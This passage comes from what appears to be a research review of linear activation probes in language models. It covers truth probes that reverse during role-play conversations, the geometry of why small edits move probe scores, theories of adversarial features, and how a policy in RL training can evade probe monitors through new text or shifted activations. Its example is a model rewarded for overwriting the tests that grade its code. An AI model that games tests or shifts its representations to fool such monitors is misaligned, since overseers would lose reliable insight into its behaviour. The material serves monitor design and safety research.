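The floor is how well a probe fitted to Bob's answers separates true from false on his prompts, and the ceiling is how well a truth probe does so on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, with probes fitted only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

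The later layers still encoded the truth on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe with truth labels on those prompts, its AUROC at the final layer was 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. A late-layer probe that matches Bob's answers is therefore using the wrong direction.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the prompts. This is disappointing because the main appeal of CCS is that it can use unlabelled data, though it would be expected if CCS follows whichever feature is most prominent.

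The experiment can't separate truth in the world from what the models believe, because fine-tuning taught them the correct answers. Bob's wrong answers also aren't always false in context, since some prompts ask "Does Bob think that...", and a wrong answer then accurately reports Bob's opinion. But the experiment does show that a model can produce a character's answer while its activations still hold the correct one.

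### Truth scores that reverse during a conversation

The most dramatic reversals come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted logistic-regression probes on Gemma 3 27B, reading the activation while the model processed "Yes" or "No" as the answer to a question. To summarise a set of questions, they used the margin

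margin = Σ [score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer]

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round.

In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues used a short prompt that declared "opposite day" and included two questions with inverted answers. The probe's margin on unrelated science questions turned negative, and the model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. They suspected that the probe was tracking the answer the model inferred it should give, so for the remaining experiments they added opposite-day prompts, labelled by factual truth, to the data used to fit the probe.

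The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations, including one where the assistant discusses its own consciousness and another where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe kept ranking general facts correctly throughout, but its margin on questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way.

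| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The results on general facts stayed stable, so the probe had not broken down generally. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and doubt that its beliefs had changed. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but replaying them still reversed the scores. In a scripted argument between two assistants about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which one was speaking, which is hard to explain if the model held a stable belief. When a user asked the model to review the chakra conversation critically, the margin moved partway back.

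Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one in which a language model with the same name becomes conscious. A probe for what the text treats as true would not necessarily follow the story, because the questions came after it had ended, when nothing in the text required the model to treat the story as true. The probe may instead track something narrower, such as what the assistant would say in its current role.

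The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about which answers about a model's consciousness are correct. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of earlier text. They could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, because that model answered the consciousness questions at chance to begin with.

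CCS also did worse than the supervised probe here. Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 of 100 CCS probes that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy with no earlier text. After a long conversation, many of these fell below chance even on general facts. The supervised probe still ranked those facts correctly, so the fault was in CCS, not in the model's representation.

The Gemma experiments didn't include the refitting test that Mallen and colleagues ran on Bob's prompts. Nobody has fitted a probe with truth labels on the chakra questions inside the conversation, so it isn't clear whether the activations still separate the factual answers from the role's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they do. Its probes generalised well across most kinds of truth, including truth in fiction, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users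 what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that invert the expected answer. Fitting one probe on all of these kinds of data restored strong performance.

### Evidence that contradicts the model

Unlike a role-play, a document in the prompt can give the model a reason to change what it believes. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one to get a "truth vector", rather than using a fixed probe. They then compared the vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt.

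The angle between the two vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply towards the middle ones. It then levelled off or rose again, depending on the passage. Passages that contradicted what the model should already know had the largest effect. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Passages that agreed with what it should know turned the vector at most 2.5 degrees further than random text did, and sometimes turned it less than random text.

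The angle also determines what would happen to a fixed probe. If v is the truth vector without the passage and v′ the vector with it, a probe that points along v keeps this share of its original separation between the true and false completions:

(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖) × cos θ

If the vector's length stays the same, a 60-degree turn halves the separation, and only a turn of more than 90 degrees reverses it. Adarsh and colleagues found that context often lengthened the vector slightly, which would partly offset the turn.

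But their vectors may not isolate truth. They produced the completions by instructing the model to support or refute the statement, so each vector also contains the difference between those two instructions. A larger angle could mean that contradictory evidence changed the model's belief, or that it changed how the model represents arguing against the evidence. Adarsh and colleagues also note that these small models may never have known some of the facts the passages contradict.

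### A sentence about the probe's own score

A truth probe can't correctly classify some statements about its own output. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if it outputs FALSE, so fitting the probe on better data can't help.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only part of the problem. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of 0.5, because 0.5 solves x = 1 − x. "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

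Jansma tried such sentences on a probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe had been fitted on 120 examples and was 94% accurate on 36 others. Its scores were erratic, although it correctly scored harmless self-referential sentences such as "This sentence is written in English". The argument shows that no probe can be right about every sentence. It has little bearing on ordinary statements, and a second probe could still correctly score a sentence about the first one.

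### Which results are errors of the probe

The table applies the three targets to each result that involves a probe's score.

| Result | Error about truth in the world? | Error about the model's belief? | Error about what the text treats as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa probes favour an answer that the prompt only mentions | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The UnifiedQA probe ignores a request for the wrong answer | No | No | No |
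| CCS reports "Banana" or "Shed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCS reports Alice's stated opinion | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Middle-layer probes keep to the truth on Bob's prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Late-layer probes follow Bob | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Gemma probe reverses on opposite day | Yes | Probably | No |
| The Gemma probe reverses on chakra questions | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Any probe scores the sentence about its own output | Always | Unclear, since the model may not know the score | Unclear |

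The entries for belief are the least certain, because no experiment here measured belief independently of both the probe and the model's answers. One could test this by keeping the chakra conversation in the model's context and asking it to act on the disputed claim outside the role, for example by giving medical advice to a new user who hasn't mentioned chakras. If the advice stayed sound while the probe's score was reversed, the probe would be wrong about the model's belief as well as about the world.

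## Why a small change can move the score

A conversation or a document can move a probe's score by giving the model something new to represent. A typo or a changed punctuation mark can also move the score, sometimes across the threshold, even though it adds almost nothing new. Simple geometry explains how a small shift in an activation can do this. It is less clear why probes depend on directions in which small shifts matter so much, and most of the evidence on that comes from image classifiers.

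### The distance to the boundary

A linear probe's boundary is the set of activations that score exactly zero. Suppose an edit to the text shifts an activation h by a vector δ. The new score is

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

so the edit changes the score by w·δ. Among all shifts of a given length r, the one that points along w changes the score most, by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The shortest shift that brings the score to zero therefore has length

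|w·h + b| / ‖w‖

For example, a probe with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 gives the activation h = (3, 4) a score of 20. Since ‖w‖ is 5, h is 4 units from the boundary, and adding (−2.4, −3.2) to h moves it there. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the score to 200 but leave the distance at 4, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an activation is far from the boundary.

A shift at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however large it is. If an edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one but moves the activation only at right angles to w, the probe makes an invariance error. The probe makes a sensitivity error when an edit moves the activation a long way along w without changing the property.

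### Chosen and random directions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random shift is almost always nearly perpendicular to w. Let u be a random unit vector in d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. This holds for any set of perpendicular axes, including one with an axis along w, so the component of u along w has a typical size of 1/√d.

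If an activation has d coordinates and the probe's weight vector is w, a random shift of length r changes the score by about r‖w‖/√d. A shift of the same length along w changes it by r‖w‖, which is √d times as much. The models Tsatsos tested have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates per activation, so this factor is about 60 to 72. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, it is 64. If one of that model's activations lies one unit from the probe's boundary, a one-unit shift straight towards the boundary reaches it, while a random one-unit shift typically moves the activation only about 1/64 of a unit towards or away from it.

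*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares random noise with the smallest shift that changes a linear classifier's decision. It proves that for random noise to have a fixed chance of changing the decision, it must be longer than that shift by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A linear classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even when the two class means are close together, so a test that uses only random noise reveals little about the worst case.

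### What edits to text can reach

An attacker can make a tiny change to every pixel of an image directly, but editing a prompt changes a language model's activations only indirectly, so only some shifts are possible. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses a related restriction, in which the shift must lie in a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The shortest shift that changes the classifier's output is then about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. With d = 4,096 and m = 250, that is about four times as long, compared with about 64 times for a shift in a completely random direction, so an attacker with a limited choice of directions can still mislead a probe with a fairly small shift.

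The shifts that changes to a text can produce aren't random, however. A difference-of-means probe computes w from the activations of real texts, so real changes to a text must be able to move its activation along w. How far an edit can move it in that direction without changing the property the probe is meant to detect is an open question.

David and colleagues measured how far small edits move activations in three language models. At the token with a typo, the activation kept roughly the same length but turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Turning a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), so the score of a linear probe with weight vector w can change by at most 2R‖w‖ sin(θ/2). The table applies this limit to a probe that reads the end of the user's message at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

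| Change | Turn at the token the probe reads | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Typo ten tokens earlier | 4.7° | 0.08 R‖w‖ |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 7.9° | 0.14 R‖w‖ |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 26.4° | 0.46 R‖w‖ |
| A different prompt altogether | 34.6° | 0.59 R‖w‖ |

A shift in a random direction would typically change the score by a sixty-fourth of these limits. Replacing one question mark with a slash rotated the activation 76% as far as replacing the entire prompt did, so the activation can shift a lot without a large change in meaning.

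The angles don't show how much of each shift lies along w, but the probe's errors offer a hint. When David and colleagues combined several ordinary typing mistakes, malicious prompts fell below the threshold more readily than benign prompts rose above it. Random shifts would raise scores about as often as they lowered them, so these edits probably tended to lower them.

### A probe that relies on a fragile feature

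A probe can be very accurate because it relies on a feature that a tiny shift in the activation can reverse. In a hypothetical example, an activation has two independent, normally distributed features. The first averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature separates the classes better, even though it varies much less. A classifier using only the first feature would be right 84.1% of the time, and one using only the second would be right 97.7% of the time.

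The most accurate weights for independent features like these are the class mean divided by the variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40. With these weights, positive examples have an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Zero is 2.24 standard deviations below the average, so the accuracy is 98.7%. But ‖w‖ is about 40, so the average positive example is only 5/40 = 0.125 from the boundary. The shortest shift to the boundary moves the first feature only from 1 to 0.997, but the second from 0.1 to −0.025.

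The difference of means gives the weights (1, 0.1), up to scale. These weights give the second feature little influence, so accuracy falls to 84.4%, but the average positive example is now 1.005 from the boundary, eight times as far. The table also includes two compromises, found by adding a constant to both variances before dividing, which works roughly like a penalty on large weights. The last column gives the accuracy when an adversary can shift every example by 0.125 in the worst direction.

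| How the weights are chosen | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 0.125 | 50% |
| 0.01 added to both variances | (0.99, 8) | 95.3% | 0.222 | 77% |
| 0.1 added to both variances | (0.91, 0.98) | 86.6% | 0.755 | 82% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0.1) | 84.4% | 1.005 | 81% |

Standardising the activations before fitting, a common practice, can undo this protection. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all have the same spread. Both Tsatsos and David et al. do this. A penalty on large weights then no longer discourages reliance on low-variance features more than on others. In the example, adding 0.01 to both variances after standardising, then converting back to the original units, gives weights in the ratio 1 to 39 instead of 1 to 8, so the probe is almost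 as fragile as it was with no penalty.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because ordinary training rewards them for using any pattern that predicts the label, including ones that people can't see and that a small change can reverse.

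They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for every input:

E[min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

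A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For a linear feature a·x, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a simple formula. If the adversary can shift the input by up to ε, then

robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖ / (standard deviation of a·x)

The standard deviation here covers both classes together. In the two-feature example, it is 1.41 for the first feature and 0.11 for the second. The first feature's usefulness is 0.71, and it falls to 0.62 when the adversary can shift the feature by 0.125. The second feature's usefulness is higher at first, at 0.89, but the same shift lowers it to −0.22, so the feature then points to the wrong class on average.

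To show that real image classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took an image, say of a dog, and changed it very slightly so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

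| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned the visible content would have misclassified ordinary images. The trained classifier still labelled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict their true class.

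The random version is weaker evidence because the changes may also have slightly strengthened visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimates that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they designed the fixed version to rule this out, since its visible features point to the wrong label.

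Ilyas and colleagues also trained a classifier to resist small changes, then built a set of images containing mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the data affects robustness even when the training method stays the same.

Their mathematical model is close to the two-feature example. Each class is a normal distribution with mean +μ or −μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The most accurate classifier is

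sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to any direction in which the data varies little, as with the weight of 40. Training against an adversary leaves μ unchanged but brings the covariance closer to the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction, so the weights move towards the difference of means. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data varies equally in every direction.

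Activations are unlikely to vary evenly across directions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a single direction accounted for 90% of the variance in a 27-billion-parameter model's activations on one deception dataset. A probe fitted only for accuracy would probably give large weights to directions with little variance if they also predict the label. But the relabelling experiment used images, and nobody has repeated it on texts scored by an activation probe.

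Researchers also disagree about what should count as a "useful" feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which is whether a model can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone, and concludes that these features fail it. The disagreement matters less for a linear probe, because a feature that helped to predict the label can mislead the probe whether or not it is useful for anything else.

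### Weaknesses that come from the fit

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that small changes can also mislead a classifier without altering any useful feature. He looked for changes that fooled one image classifier while ten similar classifiers still gave the right answer. He limited the size of the changes in two ways. Under both limits, the changes fooled the original classifier about 99% of the time. They transferred to newly trained classifiers in only 0.8% and 1.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% and 82.5% for standard adversarial changes.

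Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with his changes. Classifiers trained on his images were 2.5 to 2.8% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 23.7 to 33.2% for those trained on standard adversarial images. His classifiers had mostly learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, which suggests that his changes carried little or no information useful for classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of model weights.

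Overfitting can create these blind spots. Nakkiran built a dataset of nearly black and nearly white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this data. Changes of 0.01 could fool a neural network trained until it had memorised almost all 10,000 examples, because its decision boundary curved around the mislabelled images. The network was robust when training was stopped early.

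A linear probe can't bend its boundary, but it can tilt it to fit noise. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true class means are 6 units apart. With 200 examples per class, each coordinate of the estimated difference of means has a random error of about 0.1. Across all coordinates, these errors form a vector of length 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, longer than the true difference. The resulting w is

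w = true difference + noise, with ‖w‖ = √(6² + 6.4²) ≈ 8.8

Noise contributes more than half of this probe's ‖w‖², which reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary from 3 to about 2.05. Ordinary testing would barely reveal the problem, because the probe would still be about 98% accurate on new examples. A second probe fitted on fresh examples would have different noise, so the shift that takes a class mean to the first probe's boundary would take it less than halfway to the second's. The exact figures wouldn't apply to real activations, which don't vary equally in every coordinate, but many probes do have more coordinates than examples.

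Under the definition from Ilyas and colleagues, this noisy w can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Goh makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that is both useful and fragile. Nakkiran goes further, calling the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows such mixtures but point out that a mixture couldn't explain the fixed-label result. If the features were mixtures, the small changes would reverse only the useless part, and the new classifier would learn nothing that worked on ordinary images.

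They also say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Image classifiers have both kinds of weakness, and the method used to search for small changes affects which kind is found.

### Interference between features

The interference explanation starts from how a model stores information. A language model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation has coordinates, so it can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call this crowding superposition. If the features have strengths a_i and directions v_i of length 1, a probe that points along feature j gives

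v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i other than j

Features unrelated to harm can change a harmfulness probe's score if their directions overlap with the probe's. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. Suppose 64 unrelated features each overlap with the probe by that amount, and all are active at strength 1. If the overlaps have mixed signs, they mostly cancel and change the score by only about 0.125. If all are positive, they add 1, as much as harm itself would at strength 1. Ordinary text usually activates features with a mixture of signs, while a search for high-scoring inputs would favour combinations with mostly positive overlaps.

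*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they represented more features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments with networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them in the same space and generally became more vulnerable to small input changes, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist small changes reduced the crowding, so crowding and vulnerability each affected the other.

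Tests of the interference explanation on ResNet18, a real image classifier, were only indirect because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a trained network. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild activations from a small number of features, worked better on networks trained to be robust. In the last stage of the ordinary network, adversarial images activated about 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. Both results fit the explanation, but neither shows that interference caused the errors.

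*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest causal evidence, again in artificial networks. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it without changing the true class failed. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlapped and the attempts succeeded. The changes that worked closely matched those calculated from the overlaps.

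Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful changes well when that layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Their method relies on known feature directions, which are hard to obtain inside a language model.

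Unlike the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which predict the label in ordinary data, an interfering feature may be unrelated to the label and affect the score only because its direction overlaps with w. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference could still explain the relabelling experiment, because the small changes would contain interfering combinations of features that are useful for the new class.

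### Shortcuts in the fitting data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the probe's training data but not in general, such as the phrasing that Wang and colleagues blame for their probes' errors. A question mark or a formal tone may shift activations a long way, so the probe can err even when the activation starts far from the boundary.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* shows how much writing style can affect a probe's performance. It fitted probes on one deception dataset and tested them on text in eight other styles. On pirate-style text, the probes scored 0.862 with a 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.544 with a 27-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes this fragility to narrow fitting data and suggests that the largest model followed the style so thoroughly that it overwrote the features the probe used.

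Haller and colleagues might instead blame a brittle representation, which the scores of fixed probes can't rule out.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results if researchers change the model, refit the probe or penalise large weights. Here, a misleading edit "transfers" if it also misleads a probe fitted on another model. Most entries in the table are inferences from the mathematics and the image experiments, because researchers have rarely tested them on probes.

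| Source of the weakness | Transfer to a probe on another model | Effect of refitting | Effect of penalising large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, non-robust features | Common, if both models learn similar features | The weakness returns on ordinary data and shrinks if the new data includes edits that reverse the feature | More robust but less accurate |
| Overfitting | Rare, even between probes on the same model fitted on different samples | Fresh data moves the weakness, and more data shrinks it | More robust and more accurate, up to a point |
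| Interference | Common, if both models arrange features similarly | The probe can cancel interference that it has seen, but not all of it | Unclear |
| Shortcuts | Common, if both probes use the same fitting data | The weakness shrinks if the new data breaks the shortcut | Little effect, if the shortcut is a strong signal |

Transfer most clearly distinguishes overfitting from the other explanations. In Ilyas and colleagues' work, the image classifiers that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by changes made for the original classifier, as expected if the classifiers share features. But interference can also produce transfer. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, 5% of adversarial changes transferred when the features were independent. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their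 features in nearly the same way. Transfer would therefore be evidence against overfitting, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was useful features or interference.

In a separate test, Tsatsos applied each base model's probe to the reasoning model derived from it. The probe kept 88 to 98% of the reasoning model's separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82 to 86% expected if rotation of the harmfulness direction were the only change. An edit that misleads the probe on the base model might therefore mislead it on the reasoning model too, because w is the same and the reasoning model still separates the classes along it. This is only a reasonable guess, because Tsatsos tested ordinary prompts rather than edited ones.

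A probe trained on one model may fail on a successor because the activation space has shifted, rotated or stretched. Leask and Al Moubayed report that such changes partly explain some failures of probes moved from a base model to a fine-tuned one. An edit that misleads the probe on the first model could then fail to mislead the same probe on the successor but still mislead a probe refitted on the successor, even if both models share the same weakness.

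In the best evidence on refitting, David and colleagues added ordinary typing mistakes to the fitting data, which reduced their probe's loss of detections from 12.0 points to 3.7. Refitting therefore repaired about two-thirds of the loss without changing where the probe read its input. This fits the explanations based on fragile features and shortcuts, but a probe could also learn to cancel interference from typos if its fitting data included enough of them.

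David and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a short fixed passage after the user's message and applying the probe there, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The effect of a typo on the activations faded to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Much of this weakness therefore came from reading an activation right next to the typo, and none of the four explanations is needed for that part.

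Regularising a probe, for example by penalising large weights, should make it rely less on noise and, if its inputs are not standardised, on fragile features, but penalising the model's own weights can strengthen interference. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger penalties reduced the effective dimensions of an image classifier's activations from 29 to 6, while the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns of successful changes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A probe's developer may have little control over this, since someone else has usually already trained the model.

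### Direct evidence from language models

Very little of this evidence concerns probes on language models. Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran studied images, and the interference experiments used artificial networks and image classifiers. David and colleagues tested the effects of accidental typos, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested the effects of changes in style, but neither experiment distinguishes a useful but fragile feature from interference. The results for boundary distance and the √d factor apply to any linear probe because they follow from the formula for the score, but the formula doesn't determine which shifts will occur with text.

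Inputs optimised against an activation probe can lower its score while the behaviour it is meant to detect persists. David and colleagues cite tests in which targeted edits cut probes' accuracy from about 95% to about 80%.

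## How much of this weakness a policy in training could reach

Someone who edits a prompt to fool a probe can't change the model's weights, but training can, so the same words can produce different activations. The probe's attack surface consists of the changes that would improve a policy's probe score without making the policy less harmful or more truthful. How much of this surface a policy can reach depends on what the training procedure rewards and how strongly it optimizes for that reward.

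### Different text or different activations

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) distinguish two ways a policy can evade a probe. In "semantic evasion", the policy writes text that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In "representation evasion", the policy's activations shift so that the probe misjudges text it used to judge correctly. Wong and colleagues worry more about representation evasion, because other tools that read activations may also fail, with nothing in the text to show it.

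Running the probe on the original model as well as the trained one separates the two. Let r(x, θ) be the score of text x when the model's weights are θ, with θ₀ for the original weights. If the policy used to write x₀ and now writes x₁, then

change in score = [r(x₁, θ₀) − r(x₀, θ₀)] + [r(x₁, θ) − r(x₁, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new text, and the second is the effect of the new activations. Suppose a truth probe scores a policy's old answer −2 and its new answer 3. If the new answer scores 0.5 on the original model's activations, the new text accounts for 2.5 points of the rise and the new activations account for the other 2.5.

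### The gradient of a score that depends on the weights

Training that follows the gradient of the average score can improve it by either route. If π(x) is the probability that the policy writes x, the average score is

J(θ) = Σ π(x) r(x, θ), summed over all texts x

The weights affect both π and r, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ r(x, θ) ∇π(x) + Σ π(x) ∇r(x, θ)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is the same as

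∇J = E[r ∇log π] + E[∇r]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula ∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π] + E[∇r] for any case where the weights affect both the sampling and the quantity being averaged. The text term, E[r ∇log π], makes high-scoring text more likely, and the activation term, E[∇r], raises the scores of text the policy already writes.

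Suppose a policy gives an honest answer 90% of the time, with a probe score of 2, and a dishonest one 10% of the time, with a score of −3. Its average score is 1.5. Halving the share of dishonest answers raises the average to 1.75. Shifting the activations until the dishonest answer scores −0.5 raises it by the same amount without making dishonest answers any rarer. The gain from this shift is proportional to the share of dishonest answers, so it is small for a policy that almost never gives them.

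The activation term is also more efficient. For a linear probe, ∇r pushes the activation straight along w, while new wording can produce only the shifts that some text causes. The text term uses only the score, which the policy learns to raise by trial and error. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates of this kind tend to be noisier, and that the noise often grows with the number of sampled variables. A written answer has one such variable for every token. But the text term works even when the reward jumps at a threshold. A penalty that is either 0 or 3 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation (passing derivatives back through the network) provides no training signal.

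Ordinary policy-gradient methods treat each score as a fixed number and follow only the text term, so no single update is aimed at changing the activations for a given text. Even so, Wong and colleagues found that ordinary penalties shifted those activations. They trained a model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its code, and penalised it when a probe detected cheating. On the same text, the probe's score (from 0 to 1) was on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's.

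This is consistent with the formula, because an update that makes some text more likely also changes the activations that go with it. If that change happens to hide cheating from the probe, cheating earns more reward, training reinforces it again, and the activations may keep shifting in the same direction. If the change exposes cheating, training suppresses the cheating. Drift towards evasion could therefore sustain itself without any gradient through the probe. This is a conjecture, but it fits those runs, where the activations shifted only after cheating had become common.

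### What each training design leaves open

| Design | Evasion through text | Evasion through activations |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the policy's activations, and its score is the reward | Open | No direct gradient, but any drift affects the reward |
| The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, and its score is the reward | Open | Closed |
| Training backpropagates the score through a fixed probe into the policy | No direct gradient, but the text can change as a side effect | Open |
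| The same, with the probe refitted after every update | The same | A shift pays only until the next refit |
| The developer discards outputs that the probe flags and trains on the rest | Open for outputs that pass | No direct gradient, but drift can let more outputs pass |

If the probe uses activations from a frozen reference copy, the score no longer depends on the policy's weights, so ∇r is exactly zero. *Features as Rewards* uses this design. The policy writes a correction to a possible factual error, the original Gemma 3 12B model processes it, and the probe scores that model's activations. The developer has to run a second model during training. The design also loses part of the reason for using a probe, because the copy receives only the text, and its activations can't reveal a fact the policy has since learned or an intention the text doesn't show.

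A reference copy does not stop the policy from finding text that the probe misjudges. *Features as Rewards* limits this by multiplying the probe's score by two others, for legibility and for staying on topic. An answer that scores 0.95 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility receives a reward below 0.1. These two scores also come from the original model, so they may misjudge some text too. *Features as Rewards* reports that the intended behaviour was easier for its policy to learn than evading the probe, but acknowledges that further optimisation could change this.

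*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) backpropagates through the probe instead. For one linear probe with score z, where a positive score means "harmful", it minimises the average over the tokens of a sampled answer of

max(0, 1 + z)

The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The sampled text stays fixed during each update, so this loss depends only on the activation term. A policy could bring the loss to zero without changing its text. For example, if the highest token score is 4, the policy could shift every activation uniformly to lower all scores by 5, and later layers could in principle undo the shift before it affects the output.

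Refitting the probe defeats this trick, since the threshold moves with the activations. But the refits in that paper always reuse the labelled texts from the original fit. The probe can therefore adjust to changes in how the model represents those texts, but it isn't trained on new kinds of text that the policy has started to write.

During training, developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the original model's. The policy can still learn to mislead a probe through its activations, because the penalty does not apply to activation changes that leave the output probabilities the same. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also applies the penalty only to a separate set of ordinary instructions and answers, so it does not directly penalize changes in the policy's answers to harmful requests.

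### Measuring the optimisation pressure

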